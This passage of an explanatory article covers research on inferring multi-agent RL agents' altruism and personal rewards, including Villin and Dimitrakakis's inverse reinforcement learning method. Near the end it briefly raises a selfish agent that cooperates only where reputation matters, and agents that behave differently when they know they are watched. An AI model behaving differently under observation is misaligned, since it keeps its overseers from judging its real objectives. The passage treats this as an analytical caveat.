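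McKee and colleagues also report that the median agent earned more in diverse populations than in uniform ones, 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. But these figures pool populations with different means, and a third of the uniform populations were entirely selfish. Among diverse populations with a high mean, a wider spread was associated with a slightly higher median in HarvestPatch but had no significant effect on the median in Cleanup.

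The uniform altruists also show that behaviour can be a misleading guide to an agent's objective. The few agents that took most of the apples had the same objective as the agents that worked for them, but anyone who rated those few by what they earned or contributed would have called them selfish.

### Inferring what an agent wants

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to groups whose members may care about one another. In a group of n agents, they assume that agent i acts to maximise

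R_i = r_i + λ_i/(n − 1) × Σ r_k,

where the sum runs over the other members. Here r_i is the agent's personal reward, what it wants apart from any concern for others, and λ_i is its altruism. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 gives the others' average personal reward the same weight as its own, and one with λ = −1 wants to harm them as much as it wants to benefit itself. (Villin and Dimitrakakis call r_i the intrinsic reward, a term used here for the whole quantity that an agent maximises.)

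Suppose a cook always passes ingredients to a colleague who loves cooking. The cook may enjoy passing ingredients or may care about the colleague, and both explanations fit as long as the two always work together. If someone who gets nothing out of cooking replaces the colleague, a cook who enjoys passing ingredients will carry on, but an altruistic cook will have no reason to.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. If an observer sees only one group, the personal rewards remain uncertain even if the observer already knows how altruistic everyone is. For any function φ that gives each situation a value, one can add

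γ × (the expected φ of the next situation) − (the φ of the current one)

to an agent's personal reward without changing its behaviour. The added term pays the agent for entering a situation and takes the payment back when it leaves, so no course of action becomes more attractive than before.

But if the observer sees every agent in at least two groups, and the groups differ enough in how their members behave, the observer can identify the agents' altruism exactly and their personal rewards up to a constant that doesn't affect their behaviour. If there is one more agent than a group can hold, three groups are enough for every agent to appear at least twice. In practice, it is hard to check whether the groups differ enough.

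Villin and Dimitrakakis estimated agents' altruism in simulated three-player games with four agents, scaling the errors so that random guessing would score 1. With the same total amount of data, their best method had an error of 0.024 when it used all four possible groups and 0.352 when it used one. A second method had an error of 0.059 with a single group, so watching several groups isn't always necessary, but that method was less reliable in four-player games.

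Villin and Dimitrakakis also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked each shift. They estimated each chef's objectives from the chefs' behaviour, then built an artificial partner designed to help a chef to any chosen degree. With observations of all three pairs, the partner behaved almost like one given the chef's true objectives. An earlier method, which used observations of only one pair, misestimated those objectives. When they made the partner built with that method more altruistic, the chef didn't benefit and was sometimes worse off.

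### What behaviour does not reveal

The proof assumes that agents have finished learning, know one another's personal rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. The last assumption rules out many agents that form coalitions, since an agent that cares only about fellow members has no single level of altruism. It also rules out agents whose concern for a partner depends on the partner's past behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave such agents to future work.

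Rating agents by past outcomes requires none of these assumptions, only a record of those outcomes. The rating may predict an agent's conduct well as long as its partners and incentives stay similar. But the rating reflects the agent's past partners as well as its objective and, as in Wang and colleagues' rating of Harvest players, its skill. An estimate of the agent's objective is more useful when circumstances change, for example when its next partner can't retaliate or damage its reputation.

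An observer who saw COOPER only with agents that respond to reputation would rate it highly, and might also conclude that it was altruistic. To discover its selfish objective, the observer would have to compare how it treats those agents with how it treats unconditional cooperators. The observer would also need a model that includes reputation to explain why a selfish agent cooperates at all. Even then, both the rating and the inference could be wrong if an agent behaves differently when it knows someone is watching.

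The nine types in Tennant and colleagues' simulations would make a good test, because the researchers know every agent's true objective. Surprisingly, the utilitarian agent might be assigned an altruism of zero, the same as the selfish agent. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, an altruist cares about what its partners want, but the utilitarian agent counts its partner's payoff even when the partner is a kind or aggressive agent that places no value on it. If the observations included enough such partners, the best explanation would be that the agent itself likes high total payoffs and has no altruism.
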